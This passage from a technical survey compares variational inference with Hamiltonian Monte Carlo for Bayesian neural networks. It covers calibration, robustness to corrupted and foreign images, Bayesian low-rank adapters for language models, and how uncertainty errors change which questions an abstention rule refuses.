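In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared ten methods with HMC on networks of 20 to 50 hidden units. They fixed the prior and gave every method the true noise level, so differences in the results come from the inference. HMC ran for 50,000 iterations of 100 leapfrog steps.

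The first regression problem had no training data between −1 and 1. VI's predictions were overconfident compared with HMC's, and HMC's uncertainty grew in the gap. Yet averaged over the whole test range, VI's 95 per cent intervals were slightly wider than HMC's, at 3.24 against 3.09. If VI's intervals were narrower in the gap, they must have been wider over the data, which is the pattern linear theory predicts.

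On another problem, with only two training points in the middle of the range, the intervals again had similar average widths (1.67 for VI and 1.79 for HMC), but HMC's contained 86 per cent of the test values and VI's only 46 per cent. VI's intervals missed more often partly because its central predictions were less accurate, with a typical error of 2.33 against HMC's 0.85. Starting VI from the mean of the HMC samples gave similar results, so a bad starting point was not the main cause of VI's poor performance on these networks.

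Yao and colleagues also warn against treating a good test score as evidence of a good posterior. On the problem with the gap, a method called probabilistic backpropagation had a better average log likelihood than HMC (−0.25 against −0.42), although its uncertainty in the gap was far too small. It scored well because the data happened to lie close to its predictions. The same caution applies to VI on CIFAR-10, where its predictions were well calibrated but not close to HMC's.

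Thiagarajan and colleagues fitted a network of 141 parameters to 20 points on a wavy curve, again with a gap in the middle. Compared with HMC, VI was too uncertain where there were training points and too certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The linear theory predicts this pattern, but the independence assumption may not be its only cause. In a simpler example in the same paper, VI's standard deviations for the parameters of a six-parameter network were about 6 to 16 times as large as HMC's. With 20 nearly noiseless points, the posterior around each solution should be close to Gaussian, and the best mean-field fit to a Gaussian never overstates the spread of a weight. Something besides the independence assumption, perhaps incomplete optimisation, must have widened VI's fit in that example, and may have done so in the larger network too.

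Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which method's intervals are too narrow. They fitted networks of up to 2,000 units per layer, or up to six layers, to 500 noisy points on a one-dimensional curve. With one hidden layer, HMC predicted the curve more accurately than VI at every width, but its 95 per cent intervals for the curve were too narrow, and VI's were usually better. Outside the training range, HMC's intervals contained almost none of the true values. With a sigmoid activation function, VI reverted to the prior at widths of 1,000 and 2,000, as expected from Coker and colleagues' theorem.

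Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their HMC chains explored the posterior poorly. That is plausible for the deeper networks, where HMC didn't improve with depth and sometimes got worse. But for a network with 20 units, they ran HMC from ten starting points, and combining the runs barely changed the intervals. If each chain had been stuck in a different region, combining them should have helped. Their model may be partly responsible for the narrow intervals, since its prior on the noise level has a scale of 0.001 while the noise in the data has a scale of 0.25. A noise estimate that is too low would make even the exact posterior too narrow.

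### Corrupted images

Inputs that fall in Yao and colleagues' gap or Sheinkman and Wade's missing stretches are simple out-of-distribution cases. For images, the standard test is CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images corrupted with noise, blur, fog and other effects at five intensities. Izmailov and colleagues trained on clean images only and averaged the results over 16 corruptions and all intensities.

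| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain, compared with the other two | 70.91% | 86.00% | 0.133 |
| One ordinary network | 71.04% | 72.01% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble | 76.99% | 79.29% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field VI | 75.40% | 75.47% | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 78.80% | 77.99% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 78.20% | 78.98% | 0.203 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 76.43% | 80.93% | 0.194 |
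| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 73.42% | 79.65% | 0.205 |

HMC went from the most accurate method to the least accurate. Of the four stochastic-gradient samplers, the two that agreed most with HMC on corrupted images were also the least accurate. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

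Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why HMC can be less accurate on corrupted images than the MAP solution, the single most probable setting of the weights. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC's accuracy was 44 per cent, against 69 per cent for MAP. Their explanation starts with the MNIST handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it are multiplied by zero and never affect the fit. The data therefore contain no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. HMC correctly draws them at random from that prior, while the MAP solution sets them to zero, where the prior is highest.

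If noise then brightens a corner pixel, the MAP network is unaffected, while each HMC sample multiplies the pixel by a random weight. In linear regression, these random weights cancel out in the average, so the average prediction is the same as the MAP prediction. They don't cancel in a ReLU network, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a unit's input is a standard normal draw, its average output after ReLU is 0.40 instead of zero, and this shift carries into the later layers.

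This can happen even without black pixels. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that if some weighted sum of the input features is constant throughout the training data, the posterior equals the prior in the corresponding direction of the first layer's weights. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the whole image, so the relevant inputs are small patches. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so many differences between them hardly vary in clean images. Noise makes these differences vary more, whereas shifting an image sideways leaves its patches mostly unchanged. This is consistent with the results, in which HMC performed far better on shifted and rotated digits than on noisy ones.

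VI avoids much of the damage because it misrepresents the posterior. In the earlier two-weight example, the mean-field variance across the data line was a tenth of the exact variance, so noise that pushes an input off the line disturbs VI's output much less. The one exception is a pixel that is always black. It involves a single weight, so a mean-field fit can match that weight's prior exactly, and VI is then as vulnerable as HMC.

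A test on MNIST with a fully connected network bears this out.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68% | 70% | 63.3% |

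VI's accuracy advantage over HMC on corrupted images is large for noise, brightness and stripes, and negligible for blur and scale. VI doesn't consistently beat the MAP solution, so its accuracy on these images isn't a reason to choose it over ordinary training.

These accuracies assume that the model answers every question. A model that is often wrong on corrupted images can still abstain well if its uncertainty rises with its error rate. HMC may do this, because when a feature that was constant in training becomes large enough, each sample's random weights determine its choice of class regardless of the rest of the image. If the samples choose different classes, their mutual information is high and a threshold would trigger abstention. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC's calibration on corrupted images was mixed, while its accuracy and log likelihood were clearly poor. VI's samples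 vary less in these directions, so they may disagree less on the images that VI gets wrong, which would make those errors harder to detect.

The number of samples also matters more on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that 10 HMC samples were as accurate as 1,200 on clean digits. On striped digits, accuracy rose from 28 per cent with 10 samples to 38 per cent with 1,200. An operator who chose the number of samples by testing on familiar data would use too few.

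HMC's poor robustness to corrupted images comes largely from the prior. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues gave the first layer's weights a small prior variance in directions where the training images barely vary, HMC became about as robust as a deep ensemble, though it still did poorly on some corruptions. They also found that HMC can do worse than MAP when the training set is very small, because many combinations of features may then be constant by chance.

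### Images from another dataset

Images from other datasets are a cleaner test of abstention, because a classifier of CIFAR-10's ten classes should decline most of them. Izmailov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on images from CIFAR-100 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and used the probability of the most likely class as the network's confidence. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen image from the other dataset. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

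At detecting foreign images, HMC scored 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on SVHN, only slightly better than the deep ensemble's 0.853 on both, despite HMC's heavy computation. The comparison did not include VI. Two methods designed for this task did far better on SVHN, the easier of the two datasets, scoring 0.967 and 0.991. One of them also beat HMC on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.882.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian networks resist a common class of these attacks. They proved this in the limit of infinite data and very large networks, and reported supporting experiments with both HMC and VI. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging* treats such attacks as a separate problem from corruption because they usually change the input much less.

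Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, accept the theory but not the experiments. They found errors in the published code behind several claims of robustness, including Carbone and colleagues', and the evidence of robustness disappeared once they corrected the errors. They then trained their own networks on standard image datasets with HMC, mean-field VI and two other approximations, and fairly simple attacks defeated all of these networks.

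Feng and colleagues also tested an abstention rule based on total entropy. It failed to detect altered images, even when the attacker was trying only to reduce accuracy, not to evade the rule. Attacks could also make the system reject mostly familiar images when it was supposed to reject unfamiliar ones. So neither method's posterior makes abstention secure against deliberate attacks.

The choice of method can still affect how sensitive a network is to small changes in its input. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that even in a simple network, the probability that a prediction remains stable under a bounded input change depended strongly on whether the posterior was approximated with HMC or VI. The paper suggests that VI's Gaussian assumption may be inadequate in adversarial settings.

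### Do the three chains agree with one another?

All the distances from HMC in Izmailov and colleagues' tables rest on the assumption that HMC found the posterior. Their checks on clean test images gave little reason to doubt that it did.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the check on corrupted images, using the samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released. It counted how often all three chains predicted the same class, which is a stricter measure than the agreement in the tables, where one chain is compared with the average of the other two. All three agreed on about 90 per cent of clean images, but on less than 60 per cent for some corruptions.

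Chains of 240 samples will differ somewhat by chance even if they explore the same distribution. To estimate how much, Sharma and colleagues built artificial chains by sampling at random with replacement from the first chain. The artificial chains agreed on more than 94 per cent of images for every corruption the researchers examined. The researchers concluded that each real chain had missed part of the posterior predictive distribution, and that more chains would probably reach regions that none of the three had visited.

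The resampling treats successive HMC samples as independent. If the samples are correlated, the resampling understates the differences that chance would produce, and some of the gap between 60 and 94 per cent would reflect slow movement within each chain. But a chain that moves too slowly to cover the distribution in 240 samples is also an imperfect reference.

On clean images, the HMC reference is good enough to show that VI differs from it, since the total variation between VI and HMC is 0.136, nearly twice the 0.074 between one HMC chain and the others. Better exploration of the posterior would probably not reverse the finding that VI is more confident, because averaging in predictions from regions that disagree makes the result less certain. The exact posterior may therefore be even less confident than the three-chain estimate. On heavily corrupted images, a comparison of VI with HMC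 depends much more on which chains were run.

### Sampling only part of the network

Sharma and colleagues also question whether a posterior over every weight is worth pursuing. On a small regression problem with a gap in the data, they ran HMC over the first hidden layer and fixed the other weights at their trained values. The uncertainty in the gap looked much like that from HMC over the whole network, and the run was about seven times faster. Mean-field VI over all the weights missed most of the extra uncertainty in the gap, but VI over the output layer alone captured far more of it with 200 times fewer random parameters.

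The results were similar for a much larger image classifier on CIFAR-10. Mean-field VI over all the weights was less accurate than ordinary training (94.69 against 95.61 per cent) and had a worse average log likelihood (−0.214 against −0.187). VI over only the last block and the output layer nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had the best log likelihood of the networks compared, −0.168. These partial posteriors don't approximate the full one, so their better results aren't evidence that VI had become a closer approximation to it.

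Thiagarajan and colleagues' hybrid of VI and HMC also yields a partial posterior. They applied it to a network of 172,401 parameters trained to solve a fluid-flow equation, and used HMC to sample only the 28,214 parameters that accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in VI's predictions. The hybrid's average prediction had a mean relative error of 7.5 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for VI alone.

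## Which posteriors have been fitted to large language models?

Researchers have fitted approximate posteriors to language models with up to 32 billion weights, but most of these posteriors cover only the small adapters added in fine-tuning. Many were fitted with VI. Nobody appears to have compared one with HMC, so the published tests measure how well the predictions perform, not how closely they match the exact posterior's predictions.

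### From all the weights to an adapter

*Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2025) reports that earlier Bayesian work on language models concentrated on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Fitting a posterior over every weight takes a great deal of computation at current model sizes. Mean-field VI on a model with 7 billion weights would have to fit 14 billion numbers, and HMC would take far more computation than VI. By contrast, in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, with LoRA adapters of only 4.48 million parameters.

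An adapted layer multiplies its input by

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the frozen n × d matrix from pretraining, B is n × r and A is r × d. The rank r is often 8, while n and d run into the thousands. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over A, over B, or over a few numbers placed between them.

All posterior draws share the same W₀, so they leave out the uncertainty that remained after pretraining. If a model learned something false in pretraining and the fine-tuning data don't cover it, the draws may all repeat the error with the same confidence. They disagree only if random changes to the adapter affect that answer.

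### Many adapters, one update

Different adapters can produce the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so multiplying B by R and A by its inverse changes no prediction. The earlier network y = w₁w₂x, where one weight can double while the other halves, is the simplest case. At rank 8, R has 64 entries, so each adapted layer has 64 directions along which the parameters can move without changing the update.

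A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every entry removes part of this symmetry, because it makes a huge B paired with a tiny A improbable. But the prior density doesn't change when R is a rotation, so 28 of the 64 directions remain exactly flat. Reversing the signs of both B and A also changes nothing, so the exact posterior mean of every entry is zero, and a Gaussian centred there would be centred on no update at all. VI instead settles near one of the equivalent adapters, which does no harm in itself because the others make the same predictions.

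Treating A and B as independent causes a larger error. Suppose both are single numbers, a = b = 1, with a weak prior and one training example with input 1 and noise variance 1. The data constrain only the sum of small changes in a and b, as in the earlier two-weight example. A Gaussian that includes the correlation between a and b gives the output a variance of about 1 at the training input, while one that treats them as independent gives about 2.

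Doyle and colleagues use the lost symmetry to choose the adapter's rank. They give each of the adapter's r components (a column of B and the matching row of A) its own noise level, and prove that if these levels all differ, only reordering the components and flipping their signs keep the fit in the same family. The fit is therefore tied to particular components, and VI can switch off those not needed to fit the data. In tests on DeBERTa, a small language model, the fit kept about 10 of 16 components on one task and about 2 on each of two others.

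The symmetry makes sampling less efficient, because the chain can spend a long time moving among adapters that make identical predictions. The symmetry also affects the step size. At a = b = 1, the steepest curvature of the log likelihood in the example is a² + b² = 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output is the same but the curvature is about 100, so the largest stable leapfrog step is about a seventh as long. As with whole networks, R-hat is more informative for the predictions, or for the product BA, than for the entries of A and B.

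Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) show in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the set of equivalent adapters also changes shape with the rank of the update. If the data require a rank-1 update and the adapter has rank 8, seven components are spare. A spare component has no effect if either its column of B or its row of A is zero, and the other can then take any value. These two cases form flat sets that cross where both are zero, and no Gaussian has that shape. In a simulated regression, the usual quadratic approximation matched sampling when the adapter had exactly the rank it needed, but badly underestimated the learning coefficient λ when there were seven spare components. The DeBERTa results suggest that spare components are common.

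A shortage of data creates many more flat directions than the symmetry does. Ferry and colleagues also fitted an adapter of 12,288 parameters to a linearised version of RoBERTa, another small language model, using only 512 sentence pairs, which can constrain at most 512 directions. The estimates of λ were all below 256, whereas λ would be 6,144 if the data constrained every direction. The linear theory predicts that mean-field errors are largest when parameters outnumber examples, as they do here.

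### Where each method puts the randomness

*BLoB* (2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to A and keeps a single best estimate of B. Each draw of the weights is

W = W₀ + B(M + Ω∘E)

where M holds the means of A's entries, Ω their standard deviations and E fresh standard normal noise, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. With B fixed, and its columns linearly independent, two different versions of A can't give the same update, so the symmetry disappears from the inference.

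BLoB's posterior is mean-field over A but not over W. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this posterior is equivalent to a Gaussian over the full weight matrix with a low-rank covariance. Entries in the same column of W are correlated through B, and the layer's output varies only along the r columns of B. But the posterior still treats the thousands of entries in each row of A as independent, although the features they multiply are usually correlated. For a fixed B, the layer's output is linear in A, so the excess variance that the linear theory predicts on familiar inputs could arise here too. BLoB also multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by an adjustable factor β, and any value below 1 makes its target a cold posterior.

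*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScalaBL, which needs far fewer parameters than BLoB. It inserts a vector s of r multipliers between the two low-rank matrices, so that W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, and fits a mean-field Gaussian to s alone. For a layer with 3,584 inputs and rank 8, ScalaBL adds 16 parameters, compared with 28,672 for BLoB. This saving made it possible to fit a model with 32 billion weights.

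DALorRA (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*) replaces the multipliers with random switches. It uses VI to learn the probability that each component is on, and averages predictions over ten random settings of the switches. At rank 8, a layer has at most 256 settings.

These choices affect which inputs can receive high uncertainty. In ScalaBL and DALorRA, the randomness reaches the output only through the r numbers in Ax, so an unfamiliar question whose activations x are nearly perpendicular to every row of A would get almost no epistemic uncertainty from that layer. BLoB adds separate noise to every entry of A, so any sizeable activation produces some spread.

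Training-Free Bayesianization takes an already trained adapter and adds Gaussian noise to A. It scales the noise so that, after multiplication by B, the noise has the same size in every direction in the column space of B. The resulting distribution over W is the same for all equivalent adapters. A single number sets the noise level for the whole model, and a search finds the largest value that keeps the loss on a reference dataset within a small tolerance. The width of the distribution therefore depends on the tolerance rather than on a balance between prior and likelihood.

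*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which also starts from a trained adapter. It fits a Gaussian with covariance (F + λI)⁻¹, where F measures the curvature of the loss and λ is here the precision of the prior. To make F manageable, it treats A and B as separate layers and compresses the curvature of each. Approximations of this kind normally ignore correlations between layers, the same omission that doubled the variance in the example with a and b. For predictions, Laplace-LoRA replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained adapter. This helps because a small step along a symmetry direction doesn't change the output of the linear approximation, whereas a long straight step in the real network would leave the curved set of equivalent adapters.

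An adapter ensemble trains several adapters separately and averages their predictions. Balabanov and Linander interpret it as VI with a mixture of very narrow Gaussians, one around each adapter. The symmetry between equivalent adapters is harmless here, since it doesn't matter which one a training run ends on. Part of their case for ensembles comes from image classification, where Izmailov and colleagues were able to compare methods with HMC and found that ensembles came closer to it than methods confined to one region.

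Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian to the adapter weights reached late in each of five training runs. Sampling from these Gaussians improved calibration but not accuracy. The accuracy gains came mainly from averaging weights within each run and predictions across runs.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and an adapter of rank 8, the main methods compare as follows.

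| Method | What is random | Numbers that set the spread | What determines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | Every entry of A | 32,768 | The ELBO |
| ScalaBL | 8 multipliers between B and A | 8 | The ELBO |
| DALorRA | 8 switches between B and A | 8 | The ELBO |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | Every entry of A | 1 for the whole model | The loss tolerance |
| Laplace-LoRA | Every entry of A and B | Compressed curvature matrices | The curvature at the trained adapter |
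| Adapter ensemble | The whole adapter | None | Differences between training runs |

Leaving B fixed may matter in practice. Doyle and colleagues also ran Bayes by Backprop with 9.98 million parameters, enough to give every entry of both matrices a mean and a spread. On the smallest dataset, where guessing gives 50 per cent, its accuracy averaged 57 per cent, against 69 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, and varied widely between runs. On the larger datasets the gap was at most a few points, so a lack of data may explain the poor result as much as the symmetry does.

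### A benchmark with a simple rival

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested most of these methods under the same conditions. They used Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, along with versions that accept images. Every adapter had rank 8, and methods that draw samples averaged over ten samples for each prediction. The tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so the predictive distribution covered a short fixed list of answers.

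The comparison included temperature scaling, which isn't Bayesian. It divides a trained model's log odds by one number, chosen on held-out questions so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. This temperature acts on the predictions, unlike the temperature of a cold posterior, which acts on the distribution over weights. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size.

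The detailed results for the two smallest models are more mixed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, the ECE was:

| Method | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 0.072 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.183 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.224 | 0.145 |
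| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.245 | 0.147 |

BLoB clearly beat temperature scaling on the smaller model but narrowly lost to it on the larger one. Laplace-LoRA was second best on the smaller model and second worst on the larger one. The ensemble was poorly calibrated on both models, although an ensemble was among the best calibrated methods in image classification.

With two possible answers, temperature scaling never changes which of two questions has the higher confidence, so it can't help a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE can't reveal this limitation. Temperature scaling can still correct a threshold set by Chow's rule.

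Samplawski and colleagues point out that many of the usual datasets are a poor test of fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on what it already knew. They therefore varied the amount of training data on Winogrande, where the model fills a blank with one of two names. With few examples, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning. As the training set grew from 160 examples to about 10,000, the scores of all the methods converged, as one would expect if the benefit comes from epistemic uncertainty.

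Another test used SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Samplawski and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the images and measured the total entropy of the wrong predictions. At the highest noise level, this entropy stayed low with ordinary fine-tuning but was much higher with BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling was again competitive. However, if entropy rises just as much on correct answers, an abstention threshold can't separate them from the errors.

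Only the active-learning test uses epistemic uncertainty directly. The model had to identify the formula behind a plotted curve, starting with ten labelled examples. In each round, the researchers labelled the ten most uncertain of a thousand random candidates and retrained the adapter from scratch. The Bayesian methods ranked candidates by mutual information, and the others by total entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA assigned higher probability to the correct answers on held-out questions than ordinary fine-tuning did. ScalaBL did especially well, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, an older method that randomly disables parts of the network.

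The ranking differs from the one on the calibration tests, so low ECE is not a reliable sign of a useful epistemic score. But the active-learning results may have improved either because better mutual information selected better examples or because averaging ten draws improved predictions from very little data. Separating these explanations would require training the same final model on the examples each method chose.

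### The Langevin study of October 2026

In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compared stochastic-gradient samplers with the methods in the benchmark. SGLD's usual theory assumes minibatch noise has bounded variance. When they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights, the noise included occasional very large errors and grew with distance from the final adapter. Their robust sampler is meant to withstand both. Each update takes the gradients of four training examples, finds a central point among three of them, and limits how far the fourth can pull the result from that point.

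The log loss in the table is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), and lower is better.

| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy | Log loss | ECE | SLAKE accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.40% | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.16% | 1.070 | 0.103 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.40% | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.16% | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| Adapter ensemble | 91.60% | 0.459 | 0.058 | 90.00% | 0.660 | 0.084 |
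| Laplace-LoRA | 91.90% | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.37% | 0.283 | 0.066 |
| BLoB | 90.80% | 0.299 | 0.028 | 88.87% | 0.242 | 0.021 |
| ScalaBL | 90.85% | 0.285 | 0.035 | 89.23% | 0.254 | 0.035 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 91.05% | 0.441 | 0.049 | 89.16% | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Plain Langevin sampler | 86.65% | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.86% | 0.289 | 0.059 |
| Robust Langevin sampler | 92.05% | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.63% | 0.254 | 0.051 |

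On OpenBookQA, BLoB, temperature scaling and the robust sampler are practically tied on ECE, since the results varied by 0.002 to 0.010 between random seeds. The robust sampler answered about six more of the 500 test questions correctly than BLoB did. The plain sampler lost almost five points of accuracy. On SLAKE, BLoB was clearly better calibrated than the robust sampler and had a slightly lower log loss, but it was less accurate.

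Training-Free Bayesianization improved only modestly on ordinary fine-tuning, likely in part because the benchmark's version uses the training set to choose the noise level. Fine-tuned adapters often fit that set almost perfectly, and a small tolerance on a loss near zero allows very little noise.

The samplers in this table are not substitutes for HMC. The robust sampler uses four examples at a time instead of the whole dataset, passes the gradient through AdamW (the standard optimiser for language models, which rescales each parameter's step) and never rejects a move. It also has no explicit prior, because adding one did not meaningfully change the results.

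It also adds very little noise. Sahin and colleagues multiplied the usual Langevin noise by 0.000003 on OpenBookQA and by 0.0003 on SLAKE, after tuning both values on held-out questions. If the updates were plain gradient steps on the average loss, these values would correspond to posterior temperatures of about 0.00000004 and 0.00015. AdamW makes the correspondence inexact, but on OpenBookQA the noise in a typical step is still thousands of times smaller than the step itself.

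Each prediction averages the final adapters of ten independent runs. The added noise is so small that those adapters must differ mainly because the runs saw the data in different orders or started from different points, as in an ensemble. The robust sampler therefore probably outperforms the ordinary ensemble because of the altered gradient rather than because it samples the posterior better.

The study's convergence theorems don't close the gap. They cover idealised versions of the algorithms without AdamW, and they measure convergence by relative Fisher information, which compares the slopes of the sampled and exact distributions. This measure can be close to zero even when well-separated regions have the wrong weights. In the earlier case, two regions hold 90 and 10 per cent of the posterior but get equal weight from the sampler. The measure is small because the two distributions have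 the same shape within each region. But if adapters in the first region answer "yes" and those in the second answer "no", the predicted probability of "yes" is 0.5 instead of 0.9. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the model would then abstain on a question it should answer.

### The missing reference run

No one seems to have published a run of full-batch HMC, with its accept-or-reject step, on a large language model or its adapters. Balabanov and Linander describe HMC as the gold standard and wanted to compare their ensembles with it, but found that it required too much computation.

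The nearest substitutes are much smaller. *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* (2024) reports runs of the no-U-turn sampler on transformers that classify artificial sequences and images. Each run took less than 12 hours on one GPU. Ferry and colleagues sampled RoBERTa adapters with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which includes the correction step and is equivalent to HMC with a single leapfrog step per proposal. But they adapted one matrix at a time in a linearised model, and used the samples to estimate λ, not to compare predictive distributions.

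Without a reference run, no one can tell whether BLoB's predictions are more or less certain than those of the exact posterior. Its low ECE isn't enough to tell, since on CIFAR-10 VI was better calibrated than HMC even though the two differed considerably.

HMC's computing time depends heavily on the size of the dataset. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, a typical fine-tuning run of 5,000 updates took 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU. With four examples per update, that is about 125 passes over the smallest Winogrande training set, which has 160 examples. If HMC needed 500 passes per independent draw, as in the earlier example, 30 draws would take 15,000 passes, or roughly 10 to 40 hours. At the 85,000 passes per sample that Izmailov and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, 30 draws would take between 71 and 283 days, though several GPUs could split the work by running separate chains. A comparison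 on so few examples looks feasible, and Samplawski and colleagues found Bayesian adapters most useful on small training sets.

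## When does an error in uncertainty change which questions are refused?

An abstention rule uses an uncertainty score only to decide which side of a threshold a question falls on, so the size of an error in the score doesn't determine how many refusals it changes. An error can change which questions are refused if it alters their order, or if the operator set the threshold with a different score or a different kind of question.

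### The same distortion for every question

If VI's confidence is always the same increasing function of the exact posterior's confidence, the two scores rank the questions identically. Every threshold on one score then has a matching threshold on the other that refuses the same questions. For example, if VI multiplies the exact log odds by 1.5, an exact confidence of 0.85 becomes about 0.93, so a threshold of 0.93 on VI's confidence refuses the same questions as a threshold of 0.85 on the exact confidence.

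An operator can find the right threshold without running HMC. They use a set of labelled questions to measure the error rate among the answers each candidate threshold would let through, then pick the threshold that meets the target. The only remaining error is sampling error, which Rabanser and Papernot estimate as roughly √(c(1 − c)/m) for coverage c and m labelled questions. That is two percentage points at 70 per cent coverage with 500 questions.

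An error in uncertainty can change which questions are refused when the threshold is carried over from another method. If the operator keeps a threshold of 0.85 after switching to VI, the system answers every question with an exact confidence above 0.76. Chow's rule has the same problem because it assumes the confidence is accurate.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of questions by confidence when each has two possible answers, but it can reorder questions that have more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which a model assigns unnormalised log probabilities of −2, −3 and −3 to the three answers to one question, and 0, −0.1 and −3 to the answers to another. The model is more confident about the first question at a temperature of 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but about the second at a temperature of 3 (0.428 against 0.411). They expect such swaps to be rare, and temperature scaling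 hardly changed selective accuracy in their experiments.

### An error that differs between questions

Mean-field VI distorts some predictions more than others. In the two-weight example, the exact variance was 0.1 in one direction and 1.9 in the other, while the mean-field variance was 0.19 in both. Suppose these are the variances of the log odds for two yes-or-no questions, A and B, each with a mean log odds of 2.

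A standard formula, the probit approximation, converts a mean m and a variance v into an average probability:

p ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−k)), where k = m / √(1 + πv/8)

A larger variance moves k closer to zero and the probability closer to one half. The table adds a question C, which has the same variances as A but a slightly lower mean.

| Question | Mean log odds | Exact variance | Exact confidence | Mean-field confidence |
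|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.877 | 0.873 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| C | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.866 | 0.862 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.85, a model using the exact posterior answers questions A and C but refuses B. With mean-field VI, it answers all three. Raising the mean-field threshold to 0.87 makes the model refuse C, even though the exact posterior assigns higher confidence to C than to B. No threshold on the mean-field score makes the model refuse only B, so using labelled data to choose the threshold can't correct the error.

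However, mean-field confidence is off by only 0.004 for A and 0.054 for B, even though the variance for B is ten times too small. The two methods lead to different decisions about B only if the threshold is between 0.820 and 0.873. With either method, the model answers both questions at a threshold of 0.80 and refuses both at 0.90. VI can also cause unnecessary refusals. At 0.875, the model answers A under the exact posterior but refuses it under the mean-field fit. The number of refusals that change depends on how many questions have a confidence close to the threshold.

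The same error affects a rule based on epistemic uncertainty more. Under the exact posterior, the mutual information is about 0.008 bits for A and 0.14 bits for B, but the mean-field fit gives 0.015 bits for both.

### What a bad ranking costs

Rabanser and Papernot limit the shortfall from an ideal selective classifier with a sum of five terms:

- noise in the right answers, which no model could predict;
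- approximation error, from a model that is less accurate than the best possible rule;
- ranking error, from accepting the wrong questions;
- sampling error, from a finite test set;
- a remainder for imperfect training and for deployed data that differ from the training data.

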